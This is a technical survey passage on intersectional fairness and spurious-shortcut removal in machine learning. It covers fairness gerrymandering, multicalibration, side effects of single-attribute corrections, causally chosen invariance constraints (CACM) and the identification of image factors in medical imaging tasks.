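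Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, looked for general conditions under which separate checks suffice. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which two groups receive a given prediction. If the attributes are independent in the population, and also independent among the people who receive any given prediction, the unfairness between combinations is at most the sum of the unfairness for each attribute. Small gaps can therefore still add up over many attributes. The worked example meets the first condition but not the second, because V1 always equals V2 among sick patients whom the model calls healthy. Molina and Loiseau concede that real data will almost never satisfy the conditions, and they prove a looser bound that adds a term for dependence. This bound allows exceptions for a fraction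 δ of randomly drawn comparisons, and the added term grows as 1/√δ, so the bound is less informative the fewer exceptions we allow.

The same pattern can hide in the training data. Let V1 and V2 again be fair and independent, and suppose that 90% of the patients with V1 = V2 have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others. Neither factor on its own correlates with the diagnosis. Balancing each of them against the diagnosis separately gives every case a weight of 1 and changes nothing. Yet a model that reads both factors from the image can be right 90% of the time without using the lungs. To remove this shortcut, the weights have to refer to the combination:

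u(y, v1, v2) = P(y) · P(v1, v2) / P(y, v1, v2).

Training penalties have the same limitation. If we add a penalty for differences in predictions between sexes to one for differences between scanners, both penalties are zero for the model in the worked example. *APFEx* (2025), which presents a training method for combinations of attributes, criticizes an earlier framework for adding up its fairness penalties in this way.

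### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which race (black or white) and sex are independent and evenly split in the population. A classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair by race and by sex. But it rejects every black woman and every white man. The term "gerrymandering" refers to drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party, but a classifier can end up like this without anyone intending it.

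Their remedy is to require fairness for every group g in a large class G, such as all combinations of attribute values. For acceptance rates, the requirement is

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ for every g in G,

where α(g) is the group's share of the population, β(g) is the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. In the example, black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 0 instead of 1/2, so the product is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. For women as a whole, or black people as a whole, it is zero. A second version compares false-positive rates, with α(g) counting only the members of g whose true label is negative. Applied to both kinds of error and to every combination, with γ = 0, it amounts to joint separation for a yes-or-no model.

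Even checking a finished classifier is difficult. In the auditing problem, an algorithm must either find a group in G that violates the requirement or declare the classifier fair. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations of values, and G may be infinite if it includes groups such as "everyone for whom a weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cutoff". Kearns and colleagues emphasize the computational difficulty. Data is less of an obstacle because, with the size weighting, a sample that grows only in proportion to d is enough to estimate all 2^d products.

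They prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule in G that predicts better than chance. If a group's acceptance rate differs from the average, membership in the group helps to predict the classifier's decisions. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people. If some group g has α · β = γ, then either "accept the members of g" or its opposite predicts the decisions with accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ. In the example, the rule "accepted if a black man, otherwise rejected" is right for 75% of people. Conversely, a rule that beats guessing by γ identifies a group with a violation of at least γ/2. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve this learning problem in polynomial time on every distribution, even when G contains only combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

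People have trained useful classifiers despite worst cases of this kind. The equivalence holds for each distribution separately, so if a method such as logistic regression can predict the decisions well on a particular dataset, it can also serve as an auditor there. But if the auditor finds no violation, one may still exist.

Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier through a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of error and penalties, and the Auditor finds the group with the largest fairness violation and increases the penalty on that group. The final model picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. One version of the game provably gets close to the best fair model in a polynomial number of rounds, if both players can solve their learning problems. In their experiments, they used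 a simpler version that is only guaranteed to converge in the limit.

Kearns and colleagues tried it on a dataset of 1,994 American communities, predicting which 30% had the most violent crime. They treated 18 features as protected, mostly related to race, and defined groups by cutoffs on weighted sums of these features. The trained models ranged from an error of about 12% with a violation of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no violation, compared with an error of 30% for always predicting low crime. A violation of 0.025 could mean that a group whose low-crime communities make up 5% of the data has a false-positive rate 50 percentage points away from the average. They measured all this on the training data and used linear regression as the auditor, so "no violation" means none that this auditor could find.

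The same four researchers extended the experiments to four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). Models trained to be fair on each attribute separately were still substantially unfair to subgroups, so the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. Requiring subgroup fairness made the models much fairer to subgroups and only slightly less accurate.

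### Multicalibration

Another way to protect many groups at once is to require accurate probabilities in each of them. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% turn out to have the outcome. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define multicalibration, which requires this within every group S in a large collection, up to a tolerance α:

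|E[Y | f(X) = t, X in S] − t| ≤ α for every S and every prediction t.

The groups may overlap and need not relate to protected attributes. Each group must make up at least a minimum share of the population, and a computation of limited complexity must be able to identify its members.

Multicalibration can require more than calibration for each factor. Suppose that the true probability of an outcome is 0.8 when V1 = V2 and 0.2 otherwise. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is calibrated at each value of V1 and at each value of V2, but it is wrong by 0.3 in all four combinations. Multicalibration rules it out if the collection includes those combinations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a lender that assigns the same low probability of repayment to everyone in a poor community. The average may be right, but the members who would repay lose out. If a simple rule could identify them from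 the data, a multicalibrated predictor must give them higher probabilities.

The training algorithm finds a group and a predicted value where the average outcome is too far from the prediction, shifts those predictions, and repeats. Each correction moves the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process eventually ends. The algorithm can start from any existing model without making it less accurate. For a rich collection of groups, finding the next correction is as hard as weak agnostic learning, as Kearns and colleagues also found for auditing.

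Multicalibration guarantees something quite different from joint separation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a weather forecast. For ten days, the forecast gives a 0.8 chance of rain every day in city A and 0.2 in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But on the sunny days, the forecast is still 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, which violates separation. They argue that this is no sign of discrimination, since nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance.

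In the earlier hospital example, a predictor that is multicalibrated for the four combinations of sex and cloudy patch must predict 0.97 for women with a patch, which is their actual rate of pneumonia, while the invariant predictor f* predicts 0.8. True probabilities are multicalibrated for any collection of groups, so a model can make full use of a shortcut and still be multicalibrated, as long as its probabilities are correct for the hospital that supplied the data. In a hospital where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, 80% of women with a patch have pneumonia, but the model still predicts 0.97.

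Multicalibration protects against covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but P(Y | X) does not. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a rich enough collection, a multicalibrated predictor comes close to the lowest possible risk on every such distribution. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites evidence that these predictors match, and often outperform, estimators that reweight the data to resemble a particular target population. But a change in P(V | Y) is a different kind of shift. If the image reveals the patient's sex, this shift changes P(Y | X) itself, from 0.97 to 0.80 for a woman with a patch.

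Wu and colleagues therefore extend the definition. They replace the groups with weights h(X, Y) that may depend on the target as well as the input, and require

E[h(X, Y) · (Y − t) | f(X) = t] = 0 for every prediction t.

If h is the ratio of the density under a new distribution Q to the training density, this condition means that f is calibrated on Q. When the image reveals all the factors, the ratio for our family is Q(v | y) / P(v | y), where v is the full combination of factors. If a predictor meets the condition for every Q in the family, relabelling its outputs cannot improve it in any of the hospitals.

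For this family, the extended condition implies joint separation. Calibration at t fixes the ratio of sick to healthy patients among those with prediction t. This ratio must stay the same when we change the mix of combinations among the sick alone, so every combination must have the same share of its sick patients at t. The same argument applies to the healthy. Extended multicalibration is therefore joint separation plus calibration, and is no easier to satisfy than joint separation. Wu and colleagues point out that richer weights leave fewer predictors to choose from. For example, if h(X, Y) = Y, only a predictor that is always right satisfies the condition.

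### What happens to the attributes left out

The separate checks discussed so far cover every factor, but developers often correct a model for one attribute and ignore the rest. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on the ignored attribute in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. They applied 11 methods to five datasets on income, reoffending, loan default and use of healthcare, each with two protected attributes (sex, and either race or age). For each dataset, they improved fairness for one attribute and measured it for the other. They used four types of model and three fairness metrics, which gave 120 scenarios for each method, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

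Fairness for the left-out attribute fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average, but this figure counts any decrease, however small, and random noise would produce one about half the time. The share of scenarios where the decrease was both statistically significant and large is more informative, and it averaged 29.1%. It was between 63% and 69% for three methods and below 5% for five, so harm to other attributes is a common side effect but not an inevitable one.

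Reject option classification, one of the three worst methods, shows how the harm can arise. Among people near the decision boundary, it gives the favourable outcome to those in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable outcome to the rest. Suppose a developer uses it to correct for sex. Chen and colleagues argue that the people near the boundary tend to be white women and non-white men, who each have one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute. The method then favours the white women over the non-white men, which widens the gap between the races. Another of the three methods creates synthetic examples to balance the data for one attribute, which can make the data less balanced for the other.

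Chen and colleagues also report that the side effects were rarer when the two attributes were more positively correlated (a rank correlation of −0.64 over ten tasks). This makes sense, since correcting for one of two perfectly correlated attributes also corrects for the other. But the evidence is weak, because all the correlations between attributes lay between −0.07 and 0.10. Also, two of the datasets, consecutive editions of the same healthcare data, had almost identical correlations, yet fairness fell in about 69% of scenarios on one and 50% on the other.

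Some methods did much better when Chen and colleagues gave them both attributes at once. The researchers measured the largest gap between any two of the four combinations. Reweighting the training data by combination and label reduced this gap in 90% of scenarios, and the most reliable method, which combines models trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness, reduced it in 98%. Reject option classification reduced it in only 7%. Even the best methods shrank the gap by only about a third on average. Accuracy fell slightly more than it did with one attribute (2.4% instead of 2.1%), but the loss in F1-score, which gives more weight to performance on the rarer class, doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%.

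The effects of combining methods are no more predictable than those of combining attributes. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit of twelve methods and tests them singly and together on combinations of demographic attributes. On synthetic data, with a specific bias planted for each method to correct, using several methods brought larger average improvements. On a real task, predicting strokes within two years in patients with an irregular heartbeat, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others did nothing or made matters worse. Developers therefore have to measure the result for the combined groups, because they can't infer it from the effects of the individual methods.

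### Which combinations deserve protection?

Joint criteria soon have to cover very small groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 combinations from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. Many of these groups will have few or no members in any dataset. Researchers disagree about whether a fairness criterion should apply to all of them.

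Kearns and colleagues discount small groups by multiplying each disparity by the group's size, because nobody can estimate an error rate from a handful of people. They also note that we cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Molina and Loiseau reject the size weighting because it tolerates extreme unfairness towards tiny minorities. But they too doubt that it is worth protecting every combination of attributes regardless of how much accuracy is lost. They suggest that a company gains little from a guarantee for kinds of client it will almost never meet, and that it might directly compensate the few people affected. Their own criterion limits how often a randomly drawn comparison shows a disparity above some threshold.

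Himmelreich and colleagues object to both proposals. If the tolerance is 0.01, size weighting gives no protection to a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, because even a model that is always wrong for that group and always right for everyone else would pass. Small groups often include the people whom fairness criteria exist to protect, and they may be small in the data only because of poor data collection. The weighting also discourages developers from collecting more data on these groups. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group grows to 20%, the disparity rises to 0.14, so the model looks twenty times less fair for the same performance. Against Molina and Loiseau, they argue that a criterion of equality should not permit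 severe discrimination just because it affects few people. Combinations of attributes also matter in law. According to *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission describes examples of discrimination against people with a particular combination of attributes.

A more recent proposal is to act only on disparities that chance cannot explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a training penalty that largely ignores a group's disparity until it is statistically significant, whatever the group's size. The strongest evidence for it comes from a credit dataset with 500 training cases and 32 combinations, where almost none of the disparities were significant. With the significance threshold, the model's log loss stayed at about 0.53. Without it, a strong penalty corrected for noise and raised the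 loss to about 0.69, which is what a model gets by answering 0.5 every time. The threshold mattered less on other datasets, and removing it made no difference on one about reoffending. The method also did better than its competitors on five datasets, but on a measure that counts only significant disparities, which the method was designed to reduce. Its main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that it does little to correct a real disparity in a small group if that disparity never becomes significant.

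The remaining question is whether the data must show that a model is fair or that it is unfair. Himmelreich and colleagues replace equality with a minimum accuracy c that the model should reach in every group, and describe two tests. The optimist calls the model fair unless the data show that some group falls below c, and the pessimist calls it unfair until the data show that every group is above c. With c = 70% and a group of 20 people, an observed accuracy anywhere from 55% to 80% passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. For groups this small, the verdict usually depends on which test is used. Himmelreich and colleagues say the optimist's approach may be unsuitable in some settings, and medical diagnosis seems to be one of them.

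Robustness is another reason not to discount small groups. A combination that is rare in the training hospital may be common in the next one, and the family of distributions allows this change. Molina and Loiseau say that a company's decisions should adapt if its mix of clients changes. A minimum standard for every group is useful here even if error rates differ between groups. If the error rate is at most 1 − c for every combination within each diagnosis, then the overall error, which is a weighted average of these rates, may vary between hospitals but cannot exceed 1 − c in any hospital in the family.

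## Can one independence constraint serve factors that relate to the target in different ways?

Joint separation conditions on the target for every factor. This suits the X-ray task, in which the disease produces the core features. In tasks where the core features determine the target instead, they can still depend on some factors after conditioning on the target. A model that satisfies joint separation must then discard information it should use.

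For example, let the target Y be a doctor's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" from looking at a skin lesion. Castro and colleagues classify predicting such a verdict as a causal task. The core features X* are visible properties of the lesion, such as an irregular border, and they cause the verdict (X* → Y). Suppose that doctors draw a ring of ink around lesions they find suspicious before photographing them, and let V1 record whether there is ink. Let V2 be the camera. Two clinics use different cameras, and one has more cautious doctors, so the clinic is a hidden common cause of the verdict and the camera. A model could use either the ink or the camera as a shortcut, but the constraint that removes one shortcut is wrong for the other.

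### Four relations between a factor and the target

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) analyse this problem for any number of recorded factors. In their main graph, the core features cause the target, and the core features and the factors together produce the input. They distinguish four ways a factor can relate to the target.

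An independent factor is unrelated to the target, although its distribution may change between training and test. One example is the hospital each image comes from in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. Hospitals stain their slides differently.

In the second relation, the target causes the factor, as the verdict causes the ink. The Waterbirds dataset has this structure because its makers pasted each bird onto a land or water background according to its type. MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, also has it because a contradiction between two sentences tends to introduce negation words.

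The third relation is a hidden common cause. In a satellite image dataset for predicting land use, some regions have too many examples of certain uses because data were easier to collect there. Kaur and colleagues also mention medical images in which patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill.

Finally, selection can link the factor and the target, as in Veitch and colleagues' film collection, where requiring a minimum number of reviews made genre correlate with rating.

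### Which constraint do the core features satisfy?

For each relation, we use d-separation to determine whether X* is independent of the factor V. The path through the input, X* → X ← V, is always present, but it is closed because X is a collider and we do not condition on it. Independence therefore depends on the path through the target.

For the ink, this path is the chain X* → Y → V1. It is open, so irregular lesions have ink around them more often than regular ones. Conditioning on the verdict closes it:

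X* ⊥ V1 | Y, but not X* ⊥ V1.

For the camera, the path is X* → Y ← clinic → V2. The verdict is a collider here, so the path is closed until we condition on it:

X* ⊥ V2, but not X* ⊥ V2 | Y.

Suppose patients go to one of the two clinics at random and half of all lesions have an irregular border. The cautious doctors call 90% of irregular lesions and 50% of regular ones suspicious, while the doctors at the other clinic call 50% and 10% suspicious. Half of the photographs from each camera show an irregular border. But among the lesions that doctors called suspicious, the share with an irregular border is 64% for the cautious clinic's camera and 83% for the other. Cautious doctors need less reason to be suspicious, so a suspicious verdict from them is weaker evidence of an irregular border. A model that relies only on the border therefore violates separation with respect to the camera, even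 though the camera does not affect the border.

Selection works like the ink. The path is X* → Y → S ← V, where S is membership in the dataset. Using the dataset means conditioning on S, which opens the path, and conditioning on Y closes it again. An independent factor has no path through the target, so both constraints hold.

| Relation of the factor to the target | Are core features independent of it outright? | Are they independent of it given the target? |
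|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | Yes |
| Caused by the target | No | Yes |
| Hidden common cause | Yes | No |
| Selection | No | Yes |

The table covers tasks in which the core features cause the target. Kaur and colleagues also work out the anti-causal case, in which the target causes the core features (Y → X*). In that case the target cannot be a collider between the core features and a factor, and conditioning on it is valid for all four relations. This is why joint separation caused no such trouble for pneumonia. But the conflict can appear there too if the label in an X-ray collection records the radiologist's reading rather than the disease.

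A lesion model needs one constraint of each kind, f(X) ⊥ V1 | Y for the ink and f(X) ⊥ V2 for the camera. We cannot merge the two into one four-valued factor under a single constraint, because the core features fail joint separation due to the camera and fail unconditional independence from the pair due to the ink. We also cannot compare the two cameras only among photographs with ink, since the ink is a descendant of the collider and conditioning on it opens the path between the camera and the core features.

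When data come from several environments whose populations differ, such as hospitals that see different patients, the core features correlate with the environment, and only constraints that also condition on the environment remain valid.

### Why no fixed constraint is always valid

Kaur and colleagues first argue that a risk-invariant predictor must satisfy every independence constraint that the core features satisfy. They assume that X* contains all the causes of the target, and that P(V | Y) may change between distributions while P(Y | X*) stays fixed. They then prove that no independence constraint on the core features, factors and target is valid for every graph that the four relations can produce. Neither column of the table has a "yes" in every row. A third common constraint, that the target be independent of the factor given the representation, holds only for an independent factor,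 because in the other relations the factor and target remain dependent given X*. An algorithm that always enforces the same constraint therefore enforces a wrong one on some datasets, even with a single factor. This may explain why earlier benchmark studies found no method that did well under every kind of shift.

The first step has exceptions that are missing from the theorem. A model can violate a constraint and still have the same average loss across distributions, as in the earlier example of a risk-invariant model that violates separation. The proof shows that a model which violates a constraint relates differently to the target in two distributions, but this does not imply, as the proof claims, that its average loss differs. The constraints are necessary apart from such coincidences. The table does not depend on this step, since it follows from the graphs alone.

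Separation can be the wrong constraint here, despite the earlier proof that it implies risk invariance, because that proof requires the distribution of images within each group to stay the same. If the two clinics begin to share their cameras, that distribution changes: 70% of suspicious lesions will have an irregular border whichever camera took the picture, instead of 64% for one camera and 83% for the other. Doctors will still judge a given lesion the same way. A model that calls every irregular lesion suspicious and no others is wrong in 30% of cases before and after the change.

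The assumption that P(Y | X*) stays fixed is itself strong. In the lesion example, the clinic also influences the verdict, so the assumption holds only if each clinic's share of patients and the caution of its doctors stay the same. Selection on the target can also alter P(Y | X*). Kaur and colleagues note that their theorem covers such selection only if the core features predict the target perfectly or the remaining noise is unrelated to whatever drives the selection.

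They tested the two constraints on synthetic data with one core feature and one factor, using a separate dataset for each of the three relations that involve the target. The target rose in steps with the core feature but linearly with the factor, so the shortcut through the factor was easier to learn. Consistent with the table, the constraint that conditions on the target gave better test accuracy when the target caused the factor or selection linked them, and the unconditional constraint did better when they had a hidden common cause. The common-cause dataset does not quite match the theorem, because the hidden cause altered the labels in training but not at test time, so P(Y | X*) changed as well.

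### Does reweighting avoid the conflict?

Reweighting to the balanced distribution makes the factor and the target independent without anyone having to choose a constraint. This works as intended in the anti-causal graph, but in a causal task with a hidden common cause, it creates a new dependence.

Schrouff and colleagues derive this in one line. Reweighting leaves the distribution of inputs within each group unchanged, so on the balanced distribution

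P°(X* | v) = Σ_y P(X* | y, v) · P(y).

If P(X* | y, v) did not depend on v, the right-hand side would not depend on it either. But the target is a collider, so it does depend on v. In the lesion example, the share of irregular borders was originally 50% for both cameras. After reweighting, it is

(64% + 17%) / 2 ≈ 40% for the cautious clinic's camera, and (83% + 36%) / 2 ≈ 60% for the other,

where 17% and 36% are the shares among benign verdicts. The camera no longer correlates with the verdict, but it now correlates with the border. Nor has it become useless as a shortcut. On the reweighted data, the best prediction for an irregular lesion is 0.79 if the picture comes from the cautious clinic's camera and 0.70 if it comes from the other. Before reweighting, the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, so the weights reduce the model's reason to use the camera but do not remove it.

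Adding a penalty for differences between cameras to the reweighted data makes the problem worse. The penalty would be correct on the original data, but on the reweighted data it penalizes use of the border itself. Schrouff and colleagues observed this with a language model that predicted whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful. They created an artificial factor by changing common words, such as "the" to "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy almost constant as the correlation changed. On the balanced data, medium penalties made the model less invariant, and its accuracy across the test sets was lower at similar strengths.

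Balancing alone did help in this experiment. Accuracy in the worst group was 40% for the balanced model, compared with 9% for a model that balanced only the number of helpful and unhelpful reviews. When factor and target were unrelated, the balanced model scored 58% and the other model 56%, but on each model's own training distribution they scored 57% and 66%. Schrouff and colleagues regard this last gap as a large loss of performance. Part of it is the benefit of the shortcut, since the model that balanced only the review counts could use the correlation on its own training distribution. The comparison with the penalized models is better evidence that balancing loses useful information.

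### Choosing the constraint from the graph

Kaur and colleagues propose an algorithm called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). Its user supplies the values of the factors in the training data and states how each factor relates to the target. If the task does not fit one of their standard graphs, the user supplies a full causal graph instead. CACM then applies d-separation to find the constraints that the core features satisfy, and adds a penalty for each factor to the ordinary training loss. The penalties again use the MMD, here between the model's outputs for different values of a factor. For the lesions, with one environment, the total penalty would be

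λ1 · [MMD(ink, no ink) among suspicious + MMD(ink, no ink) among benign] + λ2 · MMD(camera A, camera B).

The first part compares only photographs with the same verdict, and the second compares all of them. If a factor has more than two values, CACM sums over every pair of values. After training, the model takes only the photograph as input.

The main experiments combine one factor that the target causes with one independent factor. In the first, a network classifies digits as low or high. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% at test time. The digits are rotated by 15 and 60 degrees in training and by 90 degrees at test time. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so even a network that recognised every digit would score 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

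The second experiment uses small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting correlates strongly with category in training but not at test time, and the viewing angle changes between environments. The third uses Waterbirds, with bird type and background matching in 95% of training images. Half of the training images are darkened, and all test images have rain added. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds. "Best rival" is the highest score among 14 other methods, so the method may differ between rows.

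| Data and shifting factors | Ordinary training | Best rival | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits: both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys: viewing angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys: both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Birds: background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

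CACM did best in seven of the eight rows and practically tied in the other. When both factors shifted, however, its score on the digits was only four points above guessing, and the best rival's 49.3% was about the same as guessing. CACM kept colour from badly misleading the network, but the network recognized few of the rotated digits.

These results are weaker evidence of a conflict between constraints than the theorem might suggest. Conditioning on the target is valid both for a factor that the target causes and for one that is independent of it, so a single fixed constraint, joint separation, would have been valid for colour and rotation, and for background and weather. None of the image experiments pairs a factor that the target causes with one that shares a hidden cause with the target, the combination that requires two different constraints.

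The other methods also had less information in some experiments. For the digits and toys, they received the images and the environments, while CACM also received the colour or lighting labels. When all methods had the same labels, as for rotation and viewing angle alone, CACM had no clear lead. The birds with only a background shift are a fairer test, because the other methods received the background labels too, and CACM still led by six points. But one of those methods, which compares backgrounds within each bird type, enforces the same constraint as CACM and scored 77.0%, so something other than the choice of constraint must explain the 7.5-point gap between them. For the birds with both shifts, Kaur and colleagues also gave the other methods an environment for every combination of background and weather. This helped some and harmed others, and the best reached 57.7%, so having the labels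 was not enough by itself.

The most direct evidence comes from changing only the constraint. For the toys with a lighting shift, a penalty that compared lighting conditions across all the data gave 72.7% accuracy. Comparing them within each environment gave 76.2%, within each category 79.7%, and within each category and environment 85.4%. The graph implies the last constraint because the environments contain different toys, so the core features correlate with the environment. For the digits, where the environments draw on the same population of images, conditioning on the environment as well as the label made little difference (70.4% instead of 69.7%). All four penalties improved on ordinary training, so a wrong constraint can still be better than none, but it requires careful tuning. When Kaur and colleagues strengthened a wrong penalty, accuracy on the toys fell below 40%, whereas strengthening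 the right one hardly changed it.

They also ran CACM with the roles of the two factors swapped, specifying that the category caused the viewing angle and that lighting was independent of the category. Accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, close to the 64.0% of ordinary training. The theory predicts this result, but each score has a standard error of 1.6 points over three runs, so the drop is only about twice its own standard error.

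Kaur and colleagues chose every method's settings, including the penalty strengths, on validation data from the test distribution, as earlier work on these datasets had done. The comparison between methods is still reasonable, but the scores may be optimistic for a hospital that trains a model for unknown future sites, because it has no such data.

### A penalty for each factor is not a joint constraint

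CACM's constraints are necessary, with the exceptions mentioned above, but not sufficient. CACM applies no penalty for unrecorded factors. For recorded factors, it adds up one penalty per factor, so it can miss interactions between them, as the separate checks discussed earlier can.

With colour and rotation, the remedy is to compare all their combinations within each label, since the core features satisfy joint separation there. For ink and camera, joint separation is not available, but we can replace the constraint on the ink with a stronger one:

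f(X) ⊥ V2 and f(X) ⊥ V1 | (Y, V2).

The ink depends only on the verdict, so the core features still satisfy the second condition when we also hold the camera fixed. With the camera fixed, the condition excludes a model that uses the ink in opposite ways for the two cameras, which a comparison within each verdict alone could miss. The general version of CACM checks every possible conditioning set of recorded variables, so it would find this constraint, but the simpler penalties for the four standard relations leave it out. Each additional variable we hold fixed divides the data into smaller groups, which makes the MMD less reliable.

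### How do we know which relation holds?

CACM requires some causal knowledge but not a complete graph, and Kaur and colleagues argue that people often know how a factor relates to the target from the way they collected the data. The makers of Waterbirds, for example, know why background and bird type correlate. In other datasets the relationship is debatable. The hospital is an independent factor in Camelyon17 only if tumours are about equally common in the images from each hospital. If they were more common in one hospital's images, we would have to find out why before choosing a constraint.

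Data can show whether a factor and the target are dependent, but generally not whether the reason is causation, a common cause or selection. Kaur and colleagues describe a special case in which we can identify the reason from data. It requires records of every factor and several environments that do not correlate with the core features. If the target is independent of the environment given the factors that correlate with the target, the reason is selection. If it is not, but the input is independent of the environment given those factors and the target, the target causes the factors. Otherwise, there is a hidden common cause. But the test assumes that all the factors that correlate with the target do so for the same reason, so it cannot help with the ink and the camera, where we most need to tell the relations apart.

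Other researchers question relying on causal assumptions at all. *Moment Alignment* (2025) says these assumptions are often too restrictive, and hard to verify when there are unobserved common causes. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) similarly criticizes a different regularizer for requiring complete knowledge of the causal structure.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* presents a method that tries to learn the right constraint from data. It considers three: the representation is unconditionally independent of the environment, the representation is independent of the environment given the target, or the target is independent of the environment given the representation. The idea is that a model can satisfy the correct constraint and still predict well, whereas a wrong constraint forces it to discard useful information. During training,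 the method measures how badly the representation violates each constraint and puts most of the penalty on the one closest to holding. A version for mixed data makes this choice separately for each feature of the input.

The method can identify the structure when its assumptions hold. On synthetic data with 5,000 examples, it was right in at least 95% of runs. On five benchmarks built from published causal graphs, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs. A method that always gave the same answer would be correct on at most three of the five. The method needs environments that differ in several ways at once, including in P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), and its choices were unstable with only two environments. It also assumes faithfulness, which means the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

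Finding the right constraint did not guarantee a good model. On coloured digits with a reversed correlation at test time, the method scored 45.2%, above the 27.2% for ordinary training but below the 50% expected from guessing. Another method that always enforced the correct constraint scored 10.3%, about what a model gets by relying on colour alone. The method mentioned earlier that enforced the wrong constraint scored 21.3%, but with standard deviations of 11 to 13 points over five runs, the difference from ordinary training could be chance. The penalty strength was also chosen using the test environment.

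The method's choices have less support on real images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories, and the experiments left out each style in turn. The method chose the constraint for a causal task when photographs were left out and the one for an anti-causal task when paintings were. It is hard to see why the causal direction between a picture and its category should depend on which style is missing. Statistical tests rejected all three constraints in every case, so the chosen constraint was only the closest fit of the three. The method also works with environments rather than recorded factors, so these experiments do not test whether it could separate two factors, such as ink and camera, within the same photographs.

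## Which of the recorded factors should a model be made invariant to?

In an anti-causal task, joint separation is a valid constraint for every kind of factor, but someone still has to choose which factors to include. Hospital records may hold dozens of variables for each image. Twelve binary factors and a binary target already make 2^13 = 8,192 groups, and few datasets contain examples of all of them.

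Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, try to identify the few factors that matter. Their example is diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, which doctors can grade from photographs of the back of the eye. The quality of the camera, called a funduscope, affects the photograph, and so does the patient's sex, because men's and women's retinas differ slightly in shape. Both are image factors. Other recorded variables, which Zheng and Makar call redundant, have no direct effect on the photograph. High sugar intake can lead to retinopathy, kidney disease often accompanies it, and a patient's income may be related to the quality of the funduscope.

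### Why the image factors are enough

The model's only input is the photograph, so it can get information about a redundant factor only from the signs of disease or from an image factor. For example, a blurred photograph may suggest a low income, but only because it suggests a cheap funduscope. Once the quality of the funduscope is independent of the diagnosis, the blur no longer helps to predict the disease.

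Zheng and Makar prove that any reweighting that makes the target independent of all the image factors together is sufficient. The best predictor on the reweighted data is then E[Y | X*], as in the single-factor case, and its risk stays the same when the relation between the image factors and the target changes. Overlap has to hold only for the target and the image factors. If two of the twelve factors affect the image, it has to hold across 8 groups instead of 8,192. Overlap is again hard to satisfy with many image factors, and Zheng and Makar acknowledge that no learning method can then generalize to the missing groups without strong assumptions or more data.

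The proof assumes that the target and the recorded image factors together generate the image. It also assumes that the image factors correlate with the target but neither cause it nor are caused by it. No recorded variable may be an effect of the image, such as a doctor's comment on a photograph. The redundant factors may be related to the target and the image factors in any way.

### Two tests for each factor

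The algorithm is not given a list of the factors that affect the image, so it applies two tests to each factor V_i, holding all the other recorded factors, V_−i, fixed.

The target test asks whether the factor still tells us anything about the target:

if Y ⊥ V_i | V_−i, discard V_i.

The image test asks whether it still tells us anything about the image once we also know the target:

if X ⊥ V_i | (Y, V_−i), discard V_i.

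Sugar intake fails the image test because it is related to the image only through the disease, and conditioning on the diagnosis blocks that path. Income fails because conditioning on the funduscope blocks its path. The funduscope passes because it has a direct arrow into the image, which conditioning can't block. In theory the image test is enough, but the target test is an easier way to shorten the list because it involves no images.

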